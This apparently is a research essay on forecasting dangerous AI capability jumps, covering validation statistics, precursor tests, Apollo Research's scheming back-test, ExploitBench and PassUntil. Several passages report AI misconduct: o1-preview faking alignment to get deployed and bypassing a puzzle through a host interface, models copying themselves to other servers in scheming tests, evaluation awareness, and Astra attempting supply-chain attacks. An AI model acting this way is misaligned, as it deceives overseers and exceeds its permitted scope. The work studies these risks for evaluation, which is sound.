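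The definition of arrival also needs to be fixed. Howe first defined it as reaching half of a run's maximum score, but an unusual score late in one run made that maximum meaningless. Defining arrival as reaching an absolute score level avoids this problem.

Past transitions are easier to collect than new forecasts. In a back-test, researchers apply a rule to old models and check whether it would have predicted what later ones did, as Apollo Research has done for precursor tests (the subject of the next section). The weakness is that the researchers already know the outcome. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers*, a study of rare birds, likewise notes that researchers using simulations assess warning signals after the outcome, while conservation managers don't know whether a population is about to crash.

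Measuring a test's false-alarm rate requires cases in which the ability never arrived. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of systems that always show the standard warning signs of an abrupt change but never undergo one. It is hard to know that an AI model will never gain an ability, since more training might still produce it. Howe dealt with this by setting up training runs in which induction could not form, either because the text contained no repetition or because the network had only one layer.

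Knowing why a test works helps predict where it will fail. Howe's warning sign was an attention head that looks at the previous token, which an induction head needs. The sign never appeared in ten runs without repetition. Howe then changed the language so that this head was useful for something else, and predicted that the warning sign would become unreliable. It raised a false alarm in all ten runs where induction was impossible. Also requiring a trace of copying in the model's answers eliminated the false alarms. No number of runs in the original language could have revealed the problem.

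### How many transitions are enough

Suppose a test has warned of all *n* past transitions. If the transitions are independent and the test's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this record is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Transitions with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
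| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A test that misses 45% of transitions would still have a 5% chance of a perfect record over five, so 45% is an upper bound on the miss rate, not the probable rate. One miss in 30 transitions raises the bound from 10% to about 15%. The same calculation applies to false alarms. Howe's improved rule had none in ten runs in the altered language, so its false-alarm rate there could still be as high as 26%.

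These bounds assume independent cases, but AI models are closely related. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones and train most models on overlapping text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, so the frontier models that matter most may also be the least independent.

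Under a standard correction, 30 transitions from six model families, five from each, carry about as much information as 30/(1 + 4*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between outcomes within a family. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) estimated the correlation between overall scores within one family as 0.46 if the uncertainty came from the choice of questions and 0.92 if it came from the choice of subjects. Those figures are for leaderboard scores, but if misses were similarly correlated, the 30 transitions would carry as much information as about 11 independent ones in the first case and six in the second. The upper bound on the miss rate would rise from 10% to roughly 25% or 37%.

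Results from several models sometimes provide only one independent case. Howe examined five versions of Pythia, a family of small language models, and found that induction appeared in all of them after the same amount of training text. They shared batch and context settings, which probably determined the timing. Similarly, if a new model passes ten hacking tests that its predecessor failed, a single improvement in training could explain all ten passes.

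Small panels of models can also produce spurious correlations. Wang and colleagues initially found that models that did better on one safety benchmark did worse on another, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude, positive or negative.

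### Scores at the floor

Even a large sample does not remove the floor effect described in the previous section. If every weaker model scores zero, *x* is the same for all of them, so the rule gives the same forecast for any two models with the same gap.

By the formula above, a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. Easier tasks or more attempts can distinguish the models, but an easier task is a different test, so evaluators then have to show that that test predicts the dangerous ability.

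### Correlation through general ability

A test can seem to predict a dangerous capability because newer models are better at most things. Scores on a chess test, for example, would probably correlate with hacking ability across several years of models. That correlation would not make the chess test a useful warning of a sudden gain in hacking ability.

Zhu measured this shared improvement in 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variation and followed release date closely. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a model's average score on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variation. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that safety benchmark scores also often track general improvement, which can make an ordinary gain in ability look like progress on safety.

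For relative assessments, which compare a new model with an older one, the Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with performance across specialized fields, so that developers can draw conclusions about high-risk areas without testing each one exhaustively. It also recommends that experts look for models that perform similarly on general tests but have improved in a narrow, dangerous area. The approach is reasonable while abilities rise together. But in a sudden gain, one ability pulls ahead of the others, so years of good correlation may be of little use in predicting it.

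A proposed warning test should therefore have to beat a simple forecast from general ability or release date. In Zhu's comparison, replacing the single average with three factors increased the explained variation in the four work benchmarks from 77% to 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with linear methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse. Wang and colleagues made a similar adjustment for three agent-safety benchmarks and found no significant link between the remaining differences in safety scores and success at customer-service tasks. With about 20 models, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so they could have missed a useful relationship.

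### When a score changes its meaning

A rule from *x* to *y* also assumes that the test measures the same thing in different models. A puzzle might test reasoning in a weak model and memory in a stronger one whose training data contained the answer. Psychometricians check for such changes by comparing groups of people with equal ability and looking for questions that one group finds harder. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) notes that this method requires matched groups, and that researchers have rarely applied such checks to AI benchmarks. Matching weaker and stronger models is especially awkward because they differ in ability by definition.

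There is tentative evidence that the relationships between abilities change. Krakauer analysed scores on four benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. The groups contained eight and four models, so the drop could be due to chance. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) grouped the results of more than 80 models by type of ability and found that some groupings appeared or disappeared as models grew. It included too few models above 50 billion parameters to show much about the largest.

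Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, can also change what a score means. If a weaker model treats a test as an ordinary task and a stronger one recognizes it as a test, their scores no longer measure the same behaviour. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), evaluation awareness has already confounded some evaluation procedures. A forecasting rule built on models that did not notice the test would have no data on what happens when a model does.

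### Harmless abilities as practice cases

The central objection to all such validation is that the necessary data do not exist in time. To check a rule for predicting a dangerous ability, researchers need both models that have the ability and models that lack it. Every available model lacks it until the ability first appears, and by then the check is too late to prevent the first surprise.

Ecologists have faced the same difficulty. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) showed that the usual warning signals can be absent before a collapse, even in fairly simple ecosystem models. Knowing whether a signal will appear requires detailed knowledge of the coming change, and according to the paper, people often gain that knowledge only after the collapse.

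One way to check a prediction method is to test it on harmless abilities. Models have already gone from failing to succeeding at arithmetic, exam questions and many programming tasks, and researchers have the scores from before and after. If a method would have predicted most of those transitions, it might predict a dangerous one too. This treats the harmless abilities as a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to estimate its probability.

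There is a good argument that dangerous and harmless capabilities emerge in similar ways. The same training process produces both, and most causes of sudden gains have nothing to do with harm. For example, a 32-step attack and a 32-step accounting task both become feasible when the error rate per step falls far enough.

Dangerous abilities could still differ from harmless ones in ways that affect the forecast. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and may also leave dangerous material out of the training data. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimated dangerous ability in open models by multiplying each model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its performance on harmless ones, and acknowledged that the estimate would be too high if models were worse at the dangerous questions. Developers also use known benchmarks to deliberately improve many harmless abilities,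 whereas a dangerous ability may arrive as a by-product that nobody is tracking. Finally, back-tests usually use harmless abilities that researchers already know have arrived, which leaves out false alarms, where a test predicts an ability that doesn't arrive.

Whether the class is fair is partly an empirical question, and one check is how well harmless abilities predict each other. In Kearns's results, the average squared error was 0.66 on 17 of the 19 tasks, but 5.9 on working out schedules and 4.8 on determining who is lying. Someone who had validated the method on the 17 tasks would have been badly wrong about the other two. Choosing the two worst tasks afterwards exaggerates the contrast, but a safety forecast has to catch unusual abilities. The scheduling task depended mainly on a factor present mostly in the largest models, so the method did worst where the weaker models gave the least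 evidence of the ability.

Practice cases may be more informative if evaluators choose them by the likely cause of the jump rather than by subject. For a long cyberattack in which small errors accumulate, long office tasks may be a better guide than short questions about hacking. For an ability that might depend on a new internal mechanism, induction heads would be more relevant, though that case comes from much smaller models. Evaluators must guess the cause before the ability exists, and a wrong guess would produce a misleadingly good record.

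Dangerous abilities that have already emerged allow a more direct check. Researchers could develop a rule using only harmless abilities, freeze it, and then apply it to the models that came before the first successes on AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones and Zero Energy. If the rule missed either success, that would be strong evidence against it. But even if it predicted both and the two were independent, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 78%.

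## Testing for precursor abilities

When every model scores zero on a dangerous task, evaluators can use a precursor test, which measures an easier ability that its designers think a model needs for the task and will acquire earlier. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, proposed breaking dangerous abilities down into precursors. Developers would tell government institutes about each precursor as soon as they found it.

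### The argument from necessity

If every model that has the dangerous ability also has the precursor, then a model without the precursor does not have the dangerous ability. A model with the precursor may or may not have the dangerous ability.

This reasoning covers only the model under test. To reach a conclusion about the next model, a developer also needs to know how much earlier the precursor P appears than the dangerous capability D. Suppose D never appears until effective compute has grown to at least *G* times the level at which P appeared. If a model trained with effective compute *C* lacks P, then P can appear only above *C* and D only above *G* × *C*, so the developer can scale up to *G* × *C* before testing again. If *G* is 4, testing at every doubling of compute is frequent enough, but testing at every tenfold increase is not.

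Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, identify two premises behind safety arguments that rely on testing for precursor abilities. The first is that a model that doesn't show an ability in testing probably can't cause harm with it. The second is that evaluators will observe precursors before dangerous abilities develop. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a test can prove what a model can do, but argue that both premises depend on assumptions nobody can currently justify.

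Evaluators had already used the argument on a real model. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how Apollo Research tested GPT-4o's ability to reason about itself and about other people's beliefs, using 14 tasks. The model did well on written questions about beliefs but poorly when it had to apply such reasoning while working as an agent. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, where scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend.

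*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) expresses the risk from scheming as the product of three probabilities: that a model can scheme, that it will if it can, and that its scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome. If the absence of a precursor shows that the first probability is close to zero, the risk is close to zero whatever the other two are.

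### When the precursor is unnecessary

Evaluators can only choose precursors for the routes to a dangerous capability that they can think of. If either of two abilities could lead to the capability, the absence of one does not rule out the capability. Barnett and Thiergart expect this problem to be worst for models acting on their own, which may find methods that no human would use.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) shows that experts can easily misjudge what a task requires. OpenAI gave two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, puzzles from hacking competitions. Neither solved any college-level puzzles, but o1-preview solved 2.5% of the professional ones and o1-mini solved 3.9%. Anyone who had treated the college puzzles as a precursor would have wrongly ruled out success at the professional level. The professional set was larger and more varied, which partly explains the result.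 OpenAI also found that most of the models' solutions were shortcuts that the organisers had not foreseen. One puzzle seemed to need an advanced programming technique, the only method in the public solution guides, but a simple one was enough.

In another puzzle, the target computer failed to start because of a bug. A version of o1-preview without its final safety training found a misconfigured control interface on the host machine. It used the interface to launch a new copy of the target and read the answer from the logs, without having to exploit the flaw that the puzzle was about.

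The evidence for a stable order is better among simple abilities. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through training. It tested them on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks that chained simple operations, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. Models usually learned composite tasks after their components, and different models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

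Barnett and Thiergart wrote that there were no good methods for determining which abilities would arise first. This result narrows that claim but does little to refute it for dangerous abilities. Liu and colleagues knew the components of each composite because they had built the composites themselves, and even then the expected order did not always hold. The consistency across models also disappeared when they defined emergence relative to each model's best score instead of a fixed level of accuracy.

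### When the test misses the ability

A model may fail a test for a precursor ability that it has. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from a benchmark of buffer overflows, software flaws that let an attacker overwrite a program's memory. GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited 5% of them. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Evaluators using the original setup as a precursor test would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability.

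*Safety Cases* (2024) recommends checking for hidden ability by seeing whether a little fine-tuning makes the model succeed. This helps when evaluators have examples to train on, but as Barnett and Thiergart point out, they have none for a kind of attack nobody has discovered.

A model can fail a test for precursor P and still have dangerous capability D, either because it has D without P or because the test missed P. Even when each error is uncommon, the two add up. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of having D, 95% of models with D also have P, and the test detects P in 90% of the models that have it. A model with D then fails the test 14.5% of the time. If 80% of models without D also fail, a failure reduces the chance of D from 10% to about 2%. If the test detects P only 60% of the time and the other numbers stay the same, the chance falls only to about 6%. A precursor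 test can therefore be informative without ruling out D.

### When precursor and danger arrive together

Even a necessary and well-measured precursor gives no warning if the dangerous capability arrives before the next test. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can happen. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability may be smaller than evaluators expected, or one underlying change, such as a better training method, may produce both at once.

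Something like the second case happened between August and September 2024. Apollo rated GPT-4o weak at reasoning about itself and at applying its understanding of others' beliefs, and rated o1-preview moderate at both. But o1-preview, the model with the higher precursor scores, also showed simple forms of scheming. In some test scenarios, it followed its developers' goals only so that they would deploy it, and planned to pursue its own assigned goal afterward. Apollo still judged that o1-preview could not scheme well enough to cause a catastrophe, so the precursors may have appeared before the most serious danger.

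The gap between a warning sign and an ability can also be real but short. Howe used an attention head that attends to the previous token as a warning sign for induction heads, and found that the sign came before the ability in three families of public models. In one of them, OLMo-2, the sign was present after 1 billion tokens of training, when the ability was still absent. In Howe's own small models, halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap in training steps, but the gap was more stable as a proportion of training. Across 80 runs, the sign typically appeared about 84% of the way to the ability, which corresponds to a *G* of 1.19. To be sure of a warning, someone monitoring such a run would have to repeat the test before training had grown by about 19%.

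Howe could measure *G* because the ability appeared in dozens of cheap training runs. For a dangerous ability that no model has, evaluators must use a value measured for other abilities or guess.

### Stating the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and defend the assumptions behind their tests. For forecasts about future models, these include that the precursor ability is necessary for the dangerous capability, that the test measures the precursor well, that elicitation is adequate, and that the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability is large enough. Developers would also have to show that they had considered every relevant route to harm, that they were tracking changes in data and algorithms as well as compute, and that their forecasts were accurate. Development of high-risk systems would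 stop unless outside experts found that the assumptions held with very high probability.

The paper also argues that many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified. If so, the rule would halt any high-risk project whose safety case relied on them. People who reject that remedy can still use the list, because others can check an assumption once it is stated. For example, researchers can use past models to test the claim that no model will carry out a complete network attack until at least four times the compute at which models first steal passwords, whereas it is hard to dispute the claim that a model "lacks the precursors of serious hacking ability".

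*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies a similar standard to hacking tests on existing models. The developer must explain why the chosen tasks represent the feared attack and why the test setup gives enough evidence that the model can't do those tasks.

### Apollo Research's back-test

*Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (Apollo Research, July 2025) compares Apollo's precursor tests with its direct tests of scheming. Apollo built the precursor tests in May 2024 and based its assessment of GPT-4o on them. It published the direct tests that December. For the comparison, Apollo ran every task 100 times on each of 22 models.

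The precursor tests covered self-reasoning and theory of mind, which is the ability to reason about what others know or believe. In one self-reasoning task, the model had to notice that a filter was blocking a word it needed to include in an email, then remove the word from the filter's list. In one theory-of-mind task, a user wanted the model to order supplies for a gender-reveal party. The model had to learn the baby's sex from a doctor's email and keep it a surprise for the user by deleting two messages and saying nothing that gave it away.

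The scheming tests were the criterion. In each test, Apollo gave the model a goal and let it discover that its developers or users wanted something else. Apollo then recorded how often the model used deception or subversion, such as copying itself to another server, to pursue that goal.

Every task had an easy, a medium and a hard version, which differed in how much help the instructions gave. Apollo first checked whether these levels were in the right order and whether scores rose with a model's general ability.

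| Check | Precursor tests | Scheming tests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy version scored higher than medium | 75.9% | 55.3% |
| Medium version scored higher than easy | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| Correlation with general ability | 0.816 | 0.412 |

The remaining comparisons between easy and medium were ties. Ties were much more common between medium and hard, because many models scored zero on both.

The correlation of 0.816 means general ability accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in precursor scores, so the precursor tests may have added little to an ordinary benchmark. The weaker correlation for scheming was not statistically significant, though it was just below the usual cut-off for 22 models, about 0.42.

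Apollo then looked for a usable warning threshold, with a rule such as "no model that scores below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming". It tried ten precursor thresholds with ten scheming thresholds at each difficulty. Some pairs produced few misses, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high that the rule was almost trivially true. With stricter and more useful pairs, models often schemed without triggering the warning. Apollo considered the error rates unacceptable for high-stakes decisions.

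If precursors come first, models should also score higher on them than on scheming. They mostly did on the easy and medium versions but not on the hard ones. Apollo also fitted straight lines to predict scheming scores from precursor scores. The fit was poor, though better for the easy versions than for the medium or hard ones. Apollo concluded that the easy versions were somewhat useful and the hard ones "neutral or actively misleading".

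### Why one unexpected insight makes a bad warning

The hard precursor tasks often depended on a single idea that a model had little reason to think of. In the hard version of the email task, the instructions didn't mention a filter. The model had to suspect that something was altering its output, which almost never happens in normal use. Very capable models often didn't check and so scored zero.

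When a task requires a model to have an idea and then act on it, the chance of success is roughly the chance of having the idea multiplied by the chance of acting on it correctly. Suppose a model must suspect that there is a filter and then remove a word from the filter's list. If it suspects a filter in only 1% of runs and removes the word in 90% of those, it will succeed in 0.9% of runs, and there is about a 40% chance that 100 runs will all fail. The same model would score near 90% on an easier version that tells it about the filter. Both scores are accurate, but only the easier version shows that the model can reason about its own situation when it has a reason to.

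The scheming tasks didn't require the same kind of suspicion as the hard precursor task. The model learned of the conflict from its surroundings, for instance by opening a file that described the developers' goals. The precursor task was therefore harder than the behaviour it was meant to precede, and a model could fail it and still scheme.

The easy tasks probably did better because they removed this luck. A precursor test should be clearly easier than its target, and a capable model that fails it should fail because it lacks the relevant skill.

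### Which results survive the study's limits

Apollo calls the work a research note, less rigorous than a full paper, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from it. The suite was small, and other precursor tests may be better designed. The thresholds were also chosen in hindsight, but that would make the precursors look better than they were. An evaluator in May 2024 would have had to choose a threshold without seeing any scheming scores.

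A more serious problem is that the scheming tests measure disposition as well as ability. Apollo originally hoped that a strongly worded goal would override a model's inclinations. In *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, it acknowledges that a model scoring 0.7 may be no more capable of scheming than one scoring 0.3, because the lower-scoring model may be less willing to scheme. Even perfect precursor tests of ability could therefore predict these scores poorly.

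The study also compared each model's precursor score with the same model's scheming score, which tests concurrent rather than predictive validity. This comparison can reveal problems with necessity or measurement, but it provides little evidence about the gap. If the precursor appears before scheming, some models should have high precursor scores and low scheming scores. A straight-line fit counts those models as errors, so it penalises a precursor for giving early warning.

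Both problems can explain apparent false alarms, but neither explains the misses. An unwilling model may score low on scheming despite being able to do it, whereas a model that schemes must be able to. The misses are therefore the strongest evidence in the study that these precursor tests were unreliable. (The easy version of the self-copying task is an exception, since its instructions mention copying as an example of what to do. A model could succeed there by taking the suggestion.)

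Later back-tests by other researchers mostly concern harmless abilities. Besides the work of Howe and of Liu and colleagues, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested a method that estimates a new model's ability by comparing transcripts of its work with those of older models. The method underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025. It is a different kind of test from Apollo's, but it also became less reliable when a new training method arrived.

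### Testing the dangerous ability directly

Apollo mainly advises trying to build a test of the dangerous ability itself before settling for a precursor. This is sound for decisions about an existing model, because a successful direct test avoids arguments about whether some other skill was necessary. Apollo had already changed its own practice by then. *A Science of Scheming* lists precursor tasks for its assessments of GPT-4o and o1-preview, and direct scheming tests from o1 onwards.

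Direct tests have the floor effect that precursor tests were supposed to avoid, which limits their use in decisions about the next model. In 2024, GPT-4o failed all 100 attempts at tasks simulating a scenario that concerned OpenAI, in which a model copies itself and acquires resources without human help. By the formula in the previous section, its true success rate was probably below 3%, but that is little evidence of how its successor would perform.

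OpenAI also gave GPT-4o simplified versions of the tasks, some with hints and some covering only one part. GPT-4o often completed individual steps, such as creating login keys, but spent a lot of time fixing simple mistakes. This suggests that when every model scores zero, evaluators can keep the direct test and add versions of the same task with increasing amounts of help, then record how much help each model needs.

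These versions also test for precursors, but it is much safer to assume that the precursor is necessary. A model that can do a task alone can nearly always do it with hints, but it may not need a separate skill that evaluators have guessed is required. Apollo's results give some support to this, since models scored higher with less help in only about 8% of its comparisons between the easy and medium versions.

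Hints may supply the part of a task that makes it hard. If a model can exploit a flaw once someone has pointed it out, evaluators still don't know when a model will find such a flaw for itself. They should therefore vary which part of the task the hints give away. If a model succeeds whenever it is told where the flaw is, but never otherwise, finding the flaw is its one remaining obstacle. Evaluators can then concentrate on testing whether models find flaws unaided, and run those tests more often as training continues.

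Separate precursors are still worth testing when the full task is too dangerous or expensive to run, or when nobody knows enough about it to write hints. In those cases, it helps to look for an ability that every known way of doing the task requires. If there is no such ability, evaluators have to show that the model lacks at least one ability that each way requires.

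## Finer scoring and repeated trials

GPT-4o failed all 100 attempts at the full self-copying tasks but could often do the individual steps. Evaluators can detect this kind of partial ability by giving credit for partial progress, by helping a model past the step that blocks it, or by repeating a task until rare successes appear. These methods work only if the weaker model already has some measurable part of the ability.

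### Credit for partial progress

Suppose a task has four stages and an AI agent gets through each one 10% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in 10,000 attempts, so evaluators who run it 100 times will almost certainly see only failures. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed starting the agent at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already finished the earlier ones, and multiplying the success rates. With 100 runs per stage, or 400 in total, evaluators would see about ten successes at each stage and could roughly estimate the overall rate.

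Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested this milestone method on ten tasks, most of them attempted by GPT-4o. They ran each whole task 100 times to find the true success rate. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the method's 97.5% interval contained the true rate for nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run that ended with the right answer, the interval missed the true rate for seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low because the method measures only one route to the goal and the agents had others. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with a fixed sequence, so the underestimate is probably worse for tasks like hacking, which can be done in many ways.

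### Measuring how much help a model needs

If an agent never gets through one of the stages, the milestone estimate is zero, however well it does on the others. Phuong and colleagues proposed having a human expert steer the agent. At each step, the model suggests several actions, ranked by how likely it was to produce them, and the expert picks the first one that would make progress. The agent can continue past the blocked stage, and evaluators can see how it does afterwards.

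The method also converts the expert's help into a probability. Choosing the *i*-th suggestion counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help, and each bit halves the estimated chance that the model would succeed alone. Even accepting the first suggestion counts as one bit, so a model that needs no correction on a 20-step task gets an estimate of about one in a million. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, the estimates were far too low and had little relation to the true success rates. An underestimate is the more dangerous error here, so evaluators should use the record of help to find where a model gets stuck, not to calculate how often it would succeed.

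### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives partial credit for attacks on V8, the Chrome component that OpenAI also used in its tests of Astra. The benchmark has 41 vulnerabilities that V8's developers have since fixed. An agent gets the vulnerable software and the fix, and has up to 300 turns to build a working attack. Each turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Automatic checks test for 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers from 5 (the easiest) to 1 (the hardest). The checks change random details each time, so an agent cannot pass by copying an answer that worked before.

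The table shows how many of the 41 vulnerabilities each model took to a given level in at least one of three runs.

| Level reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 5: reaches the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| Tier 4: triggers the fault | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 16 |
| Tier 3: gains some control inside V8's protective sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
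| Tier 2: gains some control outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full success, the top of tier 1: runs its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four other models, not shown, reached tier 3 on at most ten vulnerabilities and never reached tier 2.

Lee and Brumley also ran a version in which the software sends the agent reminders, for example to keep going if it stops early. Mythos Preview fully succeeded on 16 vulnerabilities in that version. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, which makes Mythos Preview, gives a combined total of 21 of 41 for the two versions. No other model had a full success in either version. GPT-5.5's only full success came when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool.

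### Did the lower tiers give warning?

A pass-or-fail version of ExploitBench would have scored eight of the nine models zero. The tiers distinguish between these models. Kimi K2.6 could trigger faults but do little with them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could often gain some control inside the sandbox. A developer could see from these results that escaping the sandbox was the main remaining obstacle.

The tiers are much less useful for predicting when a model will get past tier 3. The eight other models reached tier 3 in 54 cases and advanced to tier 2 in only two of them. Mythos Preview advanced to tier 2 in 21 of 35 cases, and to full success in 18 of those 21. Finer scoring had moved the jump from full success to the step between tiers 3 and 2, which Cheng and colleagues call a "capability cliff". A model's tier 3 score also didn't show how close it was to making that jump. Gemini 3.1 Pro had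 more tier 3 results than GPT-5.5, but of the two, only GPT-5.5 ever got out of the sandbox.

Even this limited warning came too late. Anthropic says that no public benchmark of this kind was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when it was released, and Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in May 2026, the month after AISI reported the model's success on The Last Ones. ExploitBench is therefore a back-test, and an imperfect one, because the other models are Mythos Preview's contemporaries and not a series leading up to it. Cheng and colleagues report that only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress at tier 3, and that the strongest models of February 2026 could barely develop exploits in simulations with most defences switched off. Someone running the benchmark all along would probably have had a few months' notice at most.

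Making the whole task easier can also produce a signal. ExploitGym, a pass-or-fail benchmark of 898 vulnerabilities, switches off many of the usual defences. Cheng and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 of them by the intended route and Mythos Preview on 157. From the earlier model's score, a developer would have known that the ability existed in a weak form, but not that the next rise would be tenfold.

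By September 2026, ExploitBench had the opposite problem, because Astra had reached the maximum score. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that this 100% counts every capability Astra showed in any of five attempts at each vulnerability, so it is not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 21 of 41. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability and instead used a different one that it recalled. On OpenAI's set of 20 newer vulnerabilities, Astra still fully succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

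### Repeating a task until it works

Unlike partial credit, repeated trials don't require evaluators to know the stages of a task. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, which gives a model the same question until it has passed *r* times, usually once or twice, or has reached a cap of about 100,000 attempts. If the model takes *K* attempts to pass *r* times, its estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. When *r* = 1, a model that first passes on attempt 20,000 scores 0.005%, whereas an ordinary test would almost certainly have recorded zero.

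Hu and colleagues then derived how these tiny rates should grow. Like Schaeffer and colleagues, they multiplied the chances of getting each token right, and they assumed that the average error on each token falls as a power of the model's size. This gives

success rate ≈ exp(−*cN*^(−*α*)),

where *N* is the number of parameters, and *c* and *α* are constants for the task. Each time the model doubles in size, the negative logarithm of the success rate shrinks by the same factor. In the invented example below, that factor is 0.6.

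| Model size | Success rate | Expected successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| 8 | 8% | 8 |
| 16 | 22% | 22 |

An evaluator who makes 100 attempts at each model size will probably see no successes from the two smallest models and then a sudden gain. With several hundred thousand attempts, the same evaluator could measure the success rates in the first two rows and predict the others.

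To test the formula, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. Their other three predictions were less accurate, with errors of about 2%, 3% and 19% of the actual rate. The 2.4-billion-parameter model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used for the fit, which in this set-up means about 2.6 times the training compute. The experiment shows that very low success rates contain usable information, but it provides little evidence that the formula can predict scores after a tenfold increase in compute.

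The formula failed on a set of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples. On five, success grew faster than the formula allows, a pattern Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never passed, even with 100,000 attempts.

Hu and colleagues proved that if every step of a task follows the formula, the whole task improves more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step increasingly limits performance. Having many steps therefore would not by itself explain the acceleration. They suggest that the acceleration occurs because a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and a better one takes over as the model grows. Their data fit this explanation but do not prove it. If it is right, a curve fitted to weaker models may describe a mechanism that stronger models no longer rely on, and the forecast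 will be too low.

PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice questions, where guessing produces frequent passes, and it is expensive for long tasks. Mythos Preview's ExploitBench runs averaged $204 each, so 100,000 attempts at a single vulnerability would cost about $20 million.

### Predicting rare failures over more queries

A model can also appear safe because testers have tried too few requests. A developer might test a few thousand before release, but users then send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates from a small test how bad the worst requests in a much larger set will be.

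A model's answers vary, so a request it almost always refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They measure it for every request in the test and look at the highest values. Extreme value theory suggests that −ln(−ln *p*) should rise linearly with ln *n*, where *p* is the highest probability expected among *n* requests. They fit this line to the ten highest values and extend it to larger *n*.

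For example, suppose the highest probability of a harmful answer is one in a million among 100 requests and one in 10,000 among 1,000 requests. The line then predicts a highest probability of about 0.2% among 10,000 requests and 1.7% among 100,000. The developer would therefore know to expect a harmful answer even if the test had never produced one.

The researchers tried this on Claude models with requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, because a few forecasts were much worse. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler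 method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests instead of the ten with the highest probabilities.

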